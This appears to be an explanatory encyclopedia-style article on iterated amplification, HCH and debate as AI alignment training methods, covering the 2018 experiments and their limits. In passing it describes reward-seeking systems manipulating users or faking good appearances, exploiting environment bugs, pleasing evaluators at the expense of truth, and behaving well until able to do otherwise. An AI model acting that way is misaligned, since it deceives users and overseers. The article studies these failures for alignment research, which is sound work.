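# Human amplification as a feedback loop in AI alignment

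## The problem human amplification is meant to solve

Human amplification is a family of proposals for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A person works with copies of the current AI model to produce answers or judgements that neither could produce alone. Developers train the next model on those answers or judgements, the person works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version is iterated amplification, which the researcher Paul Christiano developed from the mid-2010s. "Amplification" here means extending what a person can do by giving them AI help, not enhancing their brain with drugs or implants.

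*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the central problem of AI alignment as creating agents that behave as their users intend. Human amplification addresses a narrower problem in that field, which is how to tell a system whether it has done well at a task that no person can perform or check.

### Where the training signal comes from

A machine learning system needs a training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or rewards used to measure how well it is doing. Researchers often take this signal as given and concentrate on learning from it, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that it has to come from somewhere. A system cannot learn a task without a training signal, and the wrong signal can lead it to learn something unintended and sometimes dangerous.

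*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, sorts tasks by who or what can supply the training signal. For some goals, a program can supply it as often as training requires, for example by scoring a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. Other goals have no formula, but people recognise success when they see it. A passenger can tell whether a car is driving well without being able to define "well".

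The paper calls some goals "beyond human scale", such as designing a public transit system. One person cannot take in all the routes, costs, passengers and side effects well enough to produce a good design, or to judge which of two designs is better. A model that imitates human planners will inherit their mistakes, and human judgements of the designs may be very far from the best available. Real outcomes eventually show how good a design was, but each data point about the long-term health of a transit system takes about ten years to arrive, which is far too slow for training.

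The paper pairs each of these sources with two ways of learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from example answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from the rewards its actions receive.

| Source of the signal | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| A person | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
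| Beyond human scale | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method, in 2018, for the tasks in the bottom row.

### Why a measurable stand-in goes wrong

Developers who face such a task usually fall back on a proxy, something they can measure soon and that tends to rise and fall with what they want. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which Christiano and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In their example, user satisfaction ratings may track long-term benefit to society quite well as long as nobody is optimising them. But an agent that maximises ratings by reinforcement learning may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

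A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Write the proxy score of an output as S = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the error in the measurement. Among ordinary outputs E may be modest and unrelated to V, so S is a fair guide. A search for the output with the highest S, however, selects for large E as well as for large V. If V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected error in an output that scores s is

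E[E | S = s] = s · σ_E² / (σ_V² + σ_E²),

where σ_V² and σ_E² are the variances of the value and the error. With equal variances, half of any score is error on average, and the overestimate grows as the search gets harder.

That case is mild because true value keeps rising along with the score. The ratings example is the damaging case, because the system can act on E directly with less effort than it takes to raise V. The system then works on appearances instead of service, and V can fall while S rises.

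The ratings story is a thought experiment, but simpler failures of the same kind have occurred in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites agents that exploited bugs in their simulated environments. Distinguishing such a degenerate solution from a good but unexpected one requires knowing what the user intended, which the proxy left out.

Human approval is also a proxy. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024), Emmons gives two formal conditions for when a system learns to please its judge at the expense of the truth. The first is that the person overestimates how good the system's behaviour was. The second is that the person rates that behaviour higher than they would have rated the behaviour of the policy that is actually best (a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions). A system can meet both conditions without saying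 anything false, by steering towards situations that look better than they are.

### Learning the standard from people

When people can judge results but cannot write down a formula for scoring them, developers can train a reward model, which predicts human judgements and uses them to score another model's outputs. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the scores r(a) and r(b) until 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) matches the probability that a person prefers a to b.

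Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the main model to earn high scores from the reward model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all used it for their chatbots. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which limits how much the main model can exploit the reward model's errors.

RLHF lets a system learn a goal that nobody could write down, but by itself it only helps when people can recognise good results. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano expects the approach to run into difficulties and possibly become unworkable, because evaluating consequences is hard and because a system that behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise may cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct. He is unsure whether these problems become fatal before or after AI has transformed human society, so the case for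 replacing RLHF early is weaker than the case for replacing it eventually. He also notes that many proposed remedies keep its basic structure of learning from expensive evaluations of actions. Within that structure, the evaluator could still be improved.

One way to do so is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a person can follow a dispute about an answer they could not have checked alone. As in iterated amplification, AI systems help the person with relevant subquestions. The main difference, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that the subquestions in a debate are answered by a debater with a side to defend, whereas iterated amplification uses an independent copy of the model with no position on the larger question.

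### Defining "better" instead of "good"

Iterated amplification starts from the difficulty of saying what a powerful system should do. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) rules out several obvious answers. A system that imitates people will not improve on human abilities, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people will not improve on human judgement. A simple written goal, such as minimising the probability that a bridge falls down, leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and a precise statement of their real goals would be incredibly complicated. Christiano proposes defining a step that turns any policy into a better one, instead of trying to define a good policy directly.

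His example is a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system asks it how to quantify solubility, and learns that the measure is how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times more soluble. The person supplied a plan for using facts the system already held. This question is easy because it splits into two look-ups and a comparison, and harder questions may not split in the same way.

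In amplification, a person uses many calls to the current model to answer better than either could alone. Amplify(H, X) stands for the human H and the model X working together. Because this combination is slow and expensive, distillation then trains a faster model to reproduce what the amplified person does, or to win the amplified person's approval. One amplification step and one distillation step make a round, and iterated amplification repeats such rounds.

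OpenAI's example of network security shows how this could reach a goal beyond human scale. No one can manage every detail of defending a large computer network. But a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. Dividing further eventually produces tasks small enough for a person to do directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. If people can both divide the larger tasks and do the smallest ones, they can train a model on the smallest tasks, use it to assemble answers to slightly larger ones, train it on those, and repeat the process with larger tasks.

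The objective is implicit in how the person splits the questions and combines the answers, and nobody writes it down at any stage. Combining answers often involves values as well as facts. For instance, someone who compares two transit designs must decide which kinds of risk are acceptable and how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. The hope is that the model picks up these value judgements as it becomes competent.

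### The layers of the stack

The parts fit together as a stack, in which each layer feeds the next:

1. Human judgement: what a person can tell about good and bad results without assistance.
2. AI help: the copies of the current model that the person consults before answering or judging.
3. Training signal: the answers, comparisons or rewards that come out of this, often by way of a reward model.
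4. Learning algorithm: the procedure, such as supervised or reinforcement learning, that adjusts a model to fit the signal.
5. Model: the system that results.

The newly trained model then becomes the person's next assistant, which creates a return path from the model to the AI-help layer. Amplification enters at that layer, and the return path makes it a loop. In ordinary RLHF, the person judges the model's outputs without the model's help. The overseer is the person, alone or with AI help, whose answers or judgements supply the signal. The overseer's abilities stay roughly the same in RLHF while the model improves, but in iterated amplification they are supposed to rise with the model.

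A flawed model can also give bad advice to the person who is supposed to catch its flaws. And a better overseer improves only the training signal. The learning algorithm still has to produce a model that does what the signal rewards, including in situations that never came up in training.

The two main alternatives each leave out part of this stack. Unaided oversight omits the AI help and trains on judgements that people make by themselves. Direct specification uses no judgements during training. Instead, the designers write down the objective or the rules in advance and train a system to satisfy them. Taylor and colleagues (2016) count choosing the right objective as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment.

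### Where the proposal came from

Christiano was writing about the idea by December 2014, when he described an agent whose overseer could consult the agent itself while rating its actions. He called this "bootstrapping", and later also "policy amplification", before dropping both terms in 2016 as too broad. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, then provided a concrete model for the idea. It used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, and repeated this until it played far better than it had at the start. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* proposes keeping this cycle but replacing the search with something that preserves alignment, such as letting a well-meaning policy think for longer. The analogy is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who won, while no such rules determine whether a transit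 plan is good.

In 2018 Ajeya Cotra summarised the scheme in a guest post, calling it "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA, a name many people still use. In October of that year, the OpenAI paper reported the first experiments, on five toy problems such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph. The model learned them almost as fast as when it was trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the human in all of them, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

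In *Iterated Amplification*, a collection of posts that began to appear in late 2018, Christiano presents the scheme as a general outline with replaceable parts for reward learning, amplification and robustness. The reasoning is inductive. The process starts with a human whose intentions are good, and at each step a team of the smartest agents so far oversees the training of a slightly smarter one. Years later, a reader asked under the opening post whether iterated amplification was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm. Christiano replied that he would call it a training strategy, not a paradigm. He thought there were limits on how capable a model trained this way could become, and he had moved on to related methods meant to get around them.

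## How the training loop works

The 2018 summary that gave iterated amplification the name IDA reduces the scheme to a few lines of pseudocode. With X for the model, the main function is:

```
IDA(H):
    X ← random initialisation
    repeat:
        X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X))
```

Distill should use narrow, robust training methods on a task the overseer already knows how to do. The pseudocode doesn't specify how to implement Distill or Amplify, so anyone who wants to run the loop has to decide which tasks X should learn, how the person and the copies of X work together, and how X learns from the result.

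In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained X to answer questions. To amplify X, H posed subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number k, and X answered each before H posed the next. H then used those answers to answer the original question. To distil the result, the researchers trained X by supervised learning to give H's final answer directly, without the subquestions.

### Four processes at once

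The pseudocode reads as if each round finishes before the next one starts. In the experiments, amplification and distillation ran side by side, as four parallel processes:

1. The system draws a question Q from a distribution D of training questions. H answers it with X's help, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Each Qᵢ is a subquestion from H, each Aᵢ is X's answer to it, and A is H's final answer.
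2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H concludes at the end.
3. The system draws more questions and answers them with H′ in place of H. This combination, Amplify(H′, X), produces question-answer pairs (Q, A).
4. X learns from those pairs by supervised learning.

H′ saves the person's time. X needs far more examples than a person could work through, but H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning to answer the questions. H therefore supplies a modest number of worked transcripts, and H′ learns from them and produces X's training data in bulk, so X never learns directly from H.

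Christiano and colleagues update H′ throughout training because part of its job is to predict how H reacts to X's subanswers, which change as X learns. At the start X answers at random, so H can do little with the subanswers. (In the experiments, the stand-in for H returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.) Later the subanswers are mostly right and H builds on them. Training H′ once on early transcripts and then freezing it would not work, because it would have seen hardly any cases of H combining good subanswers.

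X's training targets also depend on X itself. If one batch of training knocks X off course, its bad subanswers go into the next set of pairs, and X then learns from those. To damp this effect, Christiano and colleagues use a slowly averaged copy of X to generate the pairs, a technique called Polyak averaging. In its usual form, the averaged weights w̄ move a small step towards the current weights w after every batch. With the 1,000-batch horizon they chose, that is roughly

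w̄ ← w̄ + (w − w̄) / 1000.

Averaging keeps brief disturbances from having much effect on the targets, but it also delays lasting improvements by about a thousand batches, which is short compared with training runs of 100,000 to 200,000 batches. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a network's own estimates form part of its training target, uses a similar technique. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

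Every question in these experiments is about a large body of facts, called the context, such as the full list of links in a network. Only X reads all of it. To get an isolated fact, H asks a "primitive question", and the true answer comes directly from the context instead of from X. X processes each context once and reuses that work for every question and subquestion about it, which made training about ten times faster.

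### A worked example

One of the five tasks was to apply a permutation many times. A permutation rearranges a set of items, sending each to its own place. For example, a permutation σ of eight items might send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, and 4 to 7, 7 to 6 and 6 back to 4. The task is then to find where item 1 ends up after 13 applications, written σ¹³(1).

H splits every such question by the same two rules, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

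σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Thirteen is 6 + 6 + 1, so H proceeds in three steps:

1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 5.
3. H looks up σ(5) in the context and finds 2.

H answers 2, which is correct because thirteen steps take item 1 twice around its five-item loop and then three places further, through 3 and 5 to 2. The pair "σ¹³(1) = 2" becomes a training example for X.

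H split the question only once, so X had to produce each sixth power in one step. It could do this only because it had already learned from examples in which H split 6 into 3 + 3. It had learned cubes from examples in which H looked up three steps in a row. If X had not yet learned sixth powers, H's answer for 13 would have been useless, and so would the training example. X therefore learns the powers in bands, and it can learn each band only after the one below it.

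| Powers | Levels of splitting | Powers X must already know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 1 | None, since H can look up every step |
| 4 to 7 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 16 to 31 | 4 | 8 to 15 |
| 32 to 63 | 5 | 16 to 31 |

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each band. Amplify(H′, X) quickly reached almost perfect accuracy on squares and cubes, and the higher bands followed. The system moved from one band to the next without a set timetable. Throughout training, the amplified system was slightly better than X alone, and X kept catching up with it.

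The choice of training questions matters. The system picked one of the five bands at random and then a power within it, so each band got a fifth of the questions. If it had picked powers evenly between 2 and 63, only 2 questions in 62, about 3%, would have fallen in the lowest band, which all the others depend on. The designers chose the questions for every task so that any subquestion H might ask was also reasonably common in X's own training.

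The splits only produce training data, so the finished X need not contain anything like "6 + 6 + 1". Splitting σ⁶³(x) all the way down takes 63 look-ups, whereas X answers in one pass. X may solve the problem quite differently, using shortcuts that treat it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem. None of their five decompositions was an efficient algorithm when run directly.

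### What the experiment found

A hand-written program stood in for H in the experiment. The table shows how the program split each kind of question and how many times the experiment called on it. The splits for union find and shortest path are simplified.

| Task | What X must answer | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item goes after up to 63 applications | Two half-size powers, plus one look-up if the power is odd | 7,000 |
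| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to a point's connected group | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far one point in a network is from another | Find the first step, ask how far the rest is, add one | 24,000 |
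| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all binary strings that match a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained a model on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The amplified version was at worst modestly slower and used only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of calls to the program. X still trained on huge numbers of question-answer pairs, but H′ and X generated them, so the method would save the person's time, which is the scarce resource in real use.

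Producing one training pair required calling X and H′ between 3 and 10 times, and X then trained on each pair about ten times before the system discarded it. Generating the data therefore took about as much computation as training on it, which doubled the computation per question. A second worker generated data in parallel, so training took no more wall-clock time.

Accuracy also fell with each level of splitting. X was always a little less accurate than Amplify(H′, X), because X was learning to imitate it. On questions that needed one more level of splitting, Amplify(H′, X) was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below, because each correct answer requires several correct subanswers. If X gives a correct sixth power 99% of the time and its errors are independent, both sixth powers in the example above are correct about 98% of the time. In these tasks, the losses stayed small enough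 for X to learn all five levels.

These results show that the loop can be stable. The model neither settled on nonsense nor fluctuated without settling, though either could reasonably have been expected before the experiment. It learned from answers it had produced while only partly trained, and the only correct answers to whole questions it was trained on came from the loop.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the program's splits were correct by construction and its look-ups returned true facts, so every error came from the learning, not the overseer. Using a program leaves open whether people can split up real tasks, which later experiments with human participants took up, and whether a model could learn to imitate splits as messy as a person's. Christiano and colleagues expect that H′ will need far more data in realistic tasks, and may itself have to be a high-quality language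 model.

To make the results easy to check, they also chose problems that a computer can solve directly, unlike those the method is meant for. They trained X by imitation, but suspect that many important applications would instead train it on a reward learned from the amplified system. They also started with a ready-made distribution of questions. In a realistic setting, designers would start with the questions they care about and have to work out which subquestions, and subquestions of those, X will meet. This is easy in the permutation task, but could be a large part of the work for an open-ended job like securing a computer network.

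### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that gave iterated amplification a concrete model, uses a single neural network. Given a board position s, the network returns p, the probability of playing each move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which explores promising lines of play and returns improved move probabilities π. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* calls this search a "policy improvement operator" because π usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

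After each game, the rules of Go determine the winner z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the predicted winner towards the real one. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The last term, scaled by c, keeps the weights θ small to prevent overfitting. In the terms of iterated amplification, search is the amplification step and fitting the network to π is distillation.

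AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search adds. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. After forty days of distillation, the network was still more than 2,000 points weaker than the system it was learning from, and slightly weaker than the first published AlphaGo. This gap matters less for AlphaGo Zero because it still searches when it plays. In the 2018 experiments, however, X has to work alone after training, so the finished model lacks whatever distillation fails to capture.

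Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed much the same method for the board game Hex and named it expert iteration. Tree search is the expert and a neural network is the apprentice. According to them, how fast the method learns depends on the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert, which caps how good the next apprentice can become, and on how much of that gap the apprentice closes by imitation.

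Their measurements show both effects. A network trained to imitate plain tree search was about as strong as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little by comparison, since doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. Without the step that improves the expert, a version of their algorithm reduces to DAgger, an existing method for imitating a fixed expert. That step also separates iterated amplification from ordinary imitation of people.

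Expert iteration is still in use. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on it for language models. The paper explains that search concentrates computation on the current state, and training the apprentice carries the improvement over to later states.

In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of the game enter training through z, the result of each finished game. Iterated amplification has no counterpart to z. Christiano describes the program's search as playing games out to see who wins, a technique called a rollout, but fig points out in *fig's shortform* that AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and uses its network to judge positions during the search. The network may misjudge a position, but the score at the end of each game does not depend on its judgement, so training corrects the error.

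### What supplies the objective

Without such a score, X can learn an objective only from the way H splits questions and combines answers. The shortest-path task shows how this works. Nobody tells X the correct distance between two points x and y. The program that stands in for H applies two rules:

- To find the distance from x to y, answer 1 if they are directly linked. Otherwise, ask for the first point on the route, ask how far that point is from y, and add 1.
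- To find the first point on the route, get two candidates from X, or one from X and one at random from among x's neighbours. Discard any candidate that is not linked to x. If both remain, ask how far each is from y and choose the nearer one.

Choosing the nearer candidate makes this a search for the *shortest* path. If the program chose the farther one, the same process would push X towards longer routes, and no other part of the system would detect the mistake. The second rule also sends X the same question that H is trying to answer, so not every subquestion is smaller than the original. X's guess improves because the program compares it with an alternative and keeps the better of the two, much as a tree search does with moves.

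Training stops improving X when X already gives the answer that H would reach by consulting it. In permutation powering, answers that are consistent in this way must also be correct, because every chain of questions ends in looking up a true fact. Questions about what is good or wise may not end in such a fact. In the extreme case, H judges a plan by asking X whether it is good and repeating the reply, so any reply is consistent. The loop would then be stable even though X had learned nothing about plans. To avoid this, H has to add a fact, a comparison or a value judgement at each step.

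Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in a critique published by MIRI, an AI alignment research institute. He disputes the comparison with AlphaGo and rejects the assumption that a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned. In his counterexample, the parts together carry out an optimisation procedure that none of them understands, so none can tell whether it serves good or bad ends. A Go program does not face this problem in the same form, because the rules score the game as a whole. In iterated amplification, the person at each step sees one question and a few subanswers, so they may miss a fault that exists only in the system as a whole.

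### When several copies beat one

The loop also needs Amplify(H, X) to be better than X, or X has nothing to learn from it. This is easy early in training, because X is useless and H can answer simple questions alone. As X improves, H's knowledge matters less and H acts mainly as a coordinator, so the advantage has to come from using several copies of X well. Eventually H might even delegate thinking up subquestions. The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy.

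They think copies of X can realistically do better together than one copy can alone. Organisations often achieve far more than individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies have no careers or conflicting preferences to manage, because each is trained only to solve the problem it receives. They can work one after another, so they can also handle tasks that can't be done in parallel. The collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from their answers. In their transit example, any improvement that separate estimates of cost and ridership made to the overall judgement would be enough.

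As in expert iteration, X's improvement depends on both the gain from amplification, g, and the part of that gain lost through imperfect distillation, ℓ. X's answers get better only if g is greater than ℓ, so a 10% advantage is enough if X imitates well but may not be if it imitates badly. The comparison with organisations is also limited, because colleagues share years of context, while each copy of X gets only the subquestion and whatever context comes with it.

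*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the assumption on language models. The study ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of 500 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. To choose one attempt without seeing the tests that decide the score, the system used model calls to critique and reject attempts and to compare the remaining ones in pairs. The chosen attempts solved 76.4% of the tasks, which is about 78% of the possible gain from 67.0% to 79.0%.

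Several copies did beat one here, but extra attempts were not enough by themselves. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose all but one of M possible actions are good, and the model proposes each action equally often no matter which one is bad. Then no number of further proposals can help identify the bad action. Telling good actions from bad requires another source of information, such as running the code or checking a proof.

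A weak signal can be enough if many votes are combined. If a comparator picks the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ (here σ is a number, not a permutation), the chance that a majority of r independent votes gets the pair wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²). For a comparator that is right 60% of the time, 301 votes bring that chance below 0.3%. This bound requires independent votes and a positive σ. Copies of one model tend to share its misconceptions, and repeating a shared misconception adds no information. If the comparator leans towards wrong answers, voting makes errors more likely, and in some tests a misaligned comparator left the system performing worse than a single attempt. In a test with a different model and a fixed set of attempts, letting the comparator see the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible gain it captured from 24% to 40%.

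This evidence bears on only part of the assumption behind iterated amplification. No person took part, the model's weights never changed, and nobody divided the tasks into subquestions. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a modest ability to tell good answers from bad ones can produce a better answer from several attempts than from one. It also means that H must judge answers better than chance, because adding copies of X cannot make up for an overseer who doesn't.

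Resampling has a limit that division might avoid. Of the software tasks the system still failed, 89% had no correct attempt among the eight. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%. In the permutation task, if X has not yet learned thirteenth powers, eight copies of it asked for σ¹³(1) will produce eight guesses, and H has no quick way to tell which is right. If H instead divides the problem and asks for two sixth powers, the same X may already know both.

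## What repeated delegation would produce in the limit

If distillation lost nothing, each new model would answer exactly as the person and the previous model had answered together. Repeating the loop would then reproduce a tree of people, in which a person consults copies of themselves, those copies consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this idealised process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could run the full version, but iterated amplification is meant to approximate it.

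Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, defines it with a man called Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. This definition is circular, but it can be unrolled by depth:

HCH₀(Q) = H's answer to Q without help

HCHₙ(Q) = H's answer to Q with HCHₙ₋₁ to consult

Each extra level is an amplification step, so HCHₙ is Amplify(H, HCHₙ₋₁). If the starting model answers as H would alone and distillation is perfect, the model after n rounds is HCHₙ. HCH is the limit of this sequence as n grows, if that limit exists.

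What repeated delegation produces depends on how Hugh delegates. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, gives the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks copies of himself to prove them. The copy who receives the first lemma splits it again, and this continues until a copy receives a statement simple enough to prove directly. If Hugh instead passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work, and any answer fits the definition of HCH. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked whether some of the answers that fit might be bad. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique solution when chains of questions need not end. He would not count on a method happening to find the right one, and thought that researchers would have to rule out any bad solution themselves.

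Researchers now call this version weak HCH. Everyone in it exchanges messages short enough for one person to read. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which stand for text of any length and can lead to further pointers. A person asked whether a 900-page contract contradicts itself can then receive a pointer to the contract and pass on pointers to individual chapters, with a narrower question about each. Nobody in weak HCH can receive the whole contract and check it. Many writers mean the weak version when they write "HCH", while Christiano came to mean the strong one.

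### The size of the tree

Even a shallow tree needs many people. If there are five levels below the root and each person above the bottom level asks three subquestions, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 people. At 15 minutes each, they do 91 hours of work. Two-thirds of them are at the bottom and answer without help. If people at the same level work at the same time, the final answer takes six stages of 15 minutes, or an hour and a half. With perfect distillation, a model trained for five rounds would give the same answer by itself.

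Cousin_it asked what could be achieved by a much larger tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can make ten queries. That tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

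The total also overstates what the tree can do, because people in separate branches can't see each other's work. Vaniver points out that they might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Although the tree has three million years in total, nobody in it has more than a day to learn anything.

### Two separate safety questions

HCH lets researchers split the question of whether iterated amplification is safe into two parts. They can ask whether HCH itself would give good answers, and then whether a trained model would safely approximate HCH. Amplification could fail on either part, because the model might learn only to sound like HCH, or might copy it faithfully when the people in HCH reach disastrous conclusions.

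This resembles the common distinction between outer alignment (whether the training objective is right) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues it). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses the two separately for each proposal, including iterated amplification.

To approximate HCH with a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is very different from P's prediction of HCH, because the human in HCHᴾ consults predictions instead of people, so errors can enter at every level. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to build. He also defines a reinforcement learning version, max-HCH, in which an algorithm tries to produce the output that a human will rate most highly after consulting max-HCH.

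Neither max-HCH nor HCHᴾ can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match that algorithm and HCHᴾ probably could not. He also thought that a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both capability and safety.

### An analogy from complexity theory

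Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use it to estimate how far a limited judge could oversee a much stronger system. They replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and give the AI systems unlimited computing power. They then ask which yes-or-no problems H can settle with the systems' help.

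| What H receives | What H's verdict can establish | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) is true | P |
| A proposed answer x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| An answer x and an opponent's objection y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P |
| A debate of polynomial length | One side can win whatever the other says | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Debate can solve all the problems in this class only if both debaters play optimally.

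One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many primes are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of those are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge does some arithmetic and tests one number for primality instead of a million.

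In amplification, a person would ask for the count in each half and add the two. The full tree is 20 levels deep and has about two million people, half of whom test one number each. Irving and colleagues match debate to the definition of PSPACE as games of polynomial length, and amplification to the equivalent definition as recursion of polynomial depth. They therefore expect the two methods to have similar abilities in theory.

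Debate can need fewer steps than amplification. Finding the best of a thousand holiday destinations by comparing pairs takes an amplification tree about ten levels, but a debate needs only two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one. Amplification loses this disadvantage if developers train the model that asks the questions to expose flaws in the answers rather than to imitate the questions people ask.

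Hubinger first showed that weak HCH reaches at least PSPACE, then raised this to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. His list puts strong HCH at R, which contains every problem that some algorithm is guaranteed to solve eventually, and leaves ordinary debate at PSPACE.

His proof breaks a long computation into questions such as "What state is the machine in at step i, and what symbol is it reading?" H answers by asking about step i − 1 and applying one rule. The question stays short even when the step number is enormous, since 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. But the chain of questions can be 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep. This depth explains the difference from the 2018 result, which allowed only polynomially many levels. It also makes the stronger result less relevant to training, because a loop that adds one level per round would need about 2¹⁰⁰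 rounds to cover the chain.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". Their judge has limited time but never makes a mistake, and the designer can choose H to suit the problem. Real people make errors and can't be programmed. Suppose each person in the 364-person tree has an independent 1% chance of error, and any error spoils the result. The final answer is then correct only 2.6% of the time. People could check each other's work, but someone would have to design the checking process.

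The problems in these proofs also have correct answers that mathematics determines, unlike the question of how good a transit system is. Irving and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when people can't formalise how they judge. A proof that some H could oversee a powerful system doesn't show that a person could do so.

### Whether people are general enough

Irving and colleagues say the analogy suggests a threshold of judging ability above which only the AI systems' own capacity limits debate. They leave open whether humans are above it. Christiano makes a similar claim about delegation. He thinks chimpanzees can't reach arbitrary conclusions by thinking for longer, because their reasoning isn't general enough, but people above some level of ability can. On this view, a large enough tree of such people could work out anything that a more intelligent being could.

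Supporters of this claim can argue for it in small steps. Suppose a brilliant mathematician who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone slightly less able needs 100 years to make the progress the mathematician makes in one, and that the same ratio holds for two more steps down in ability. The least able of the four would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion, which is still a finite amount of time that an infinite tree could supply.

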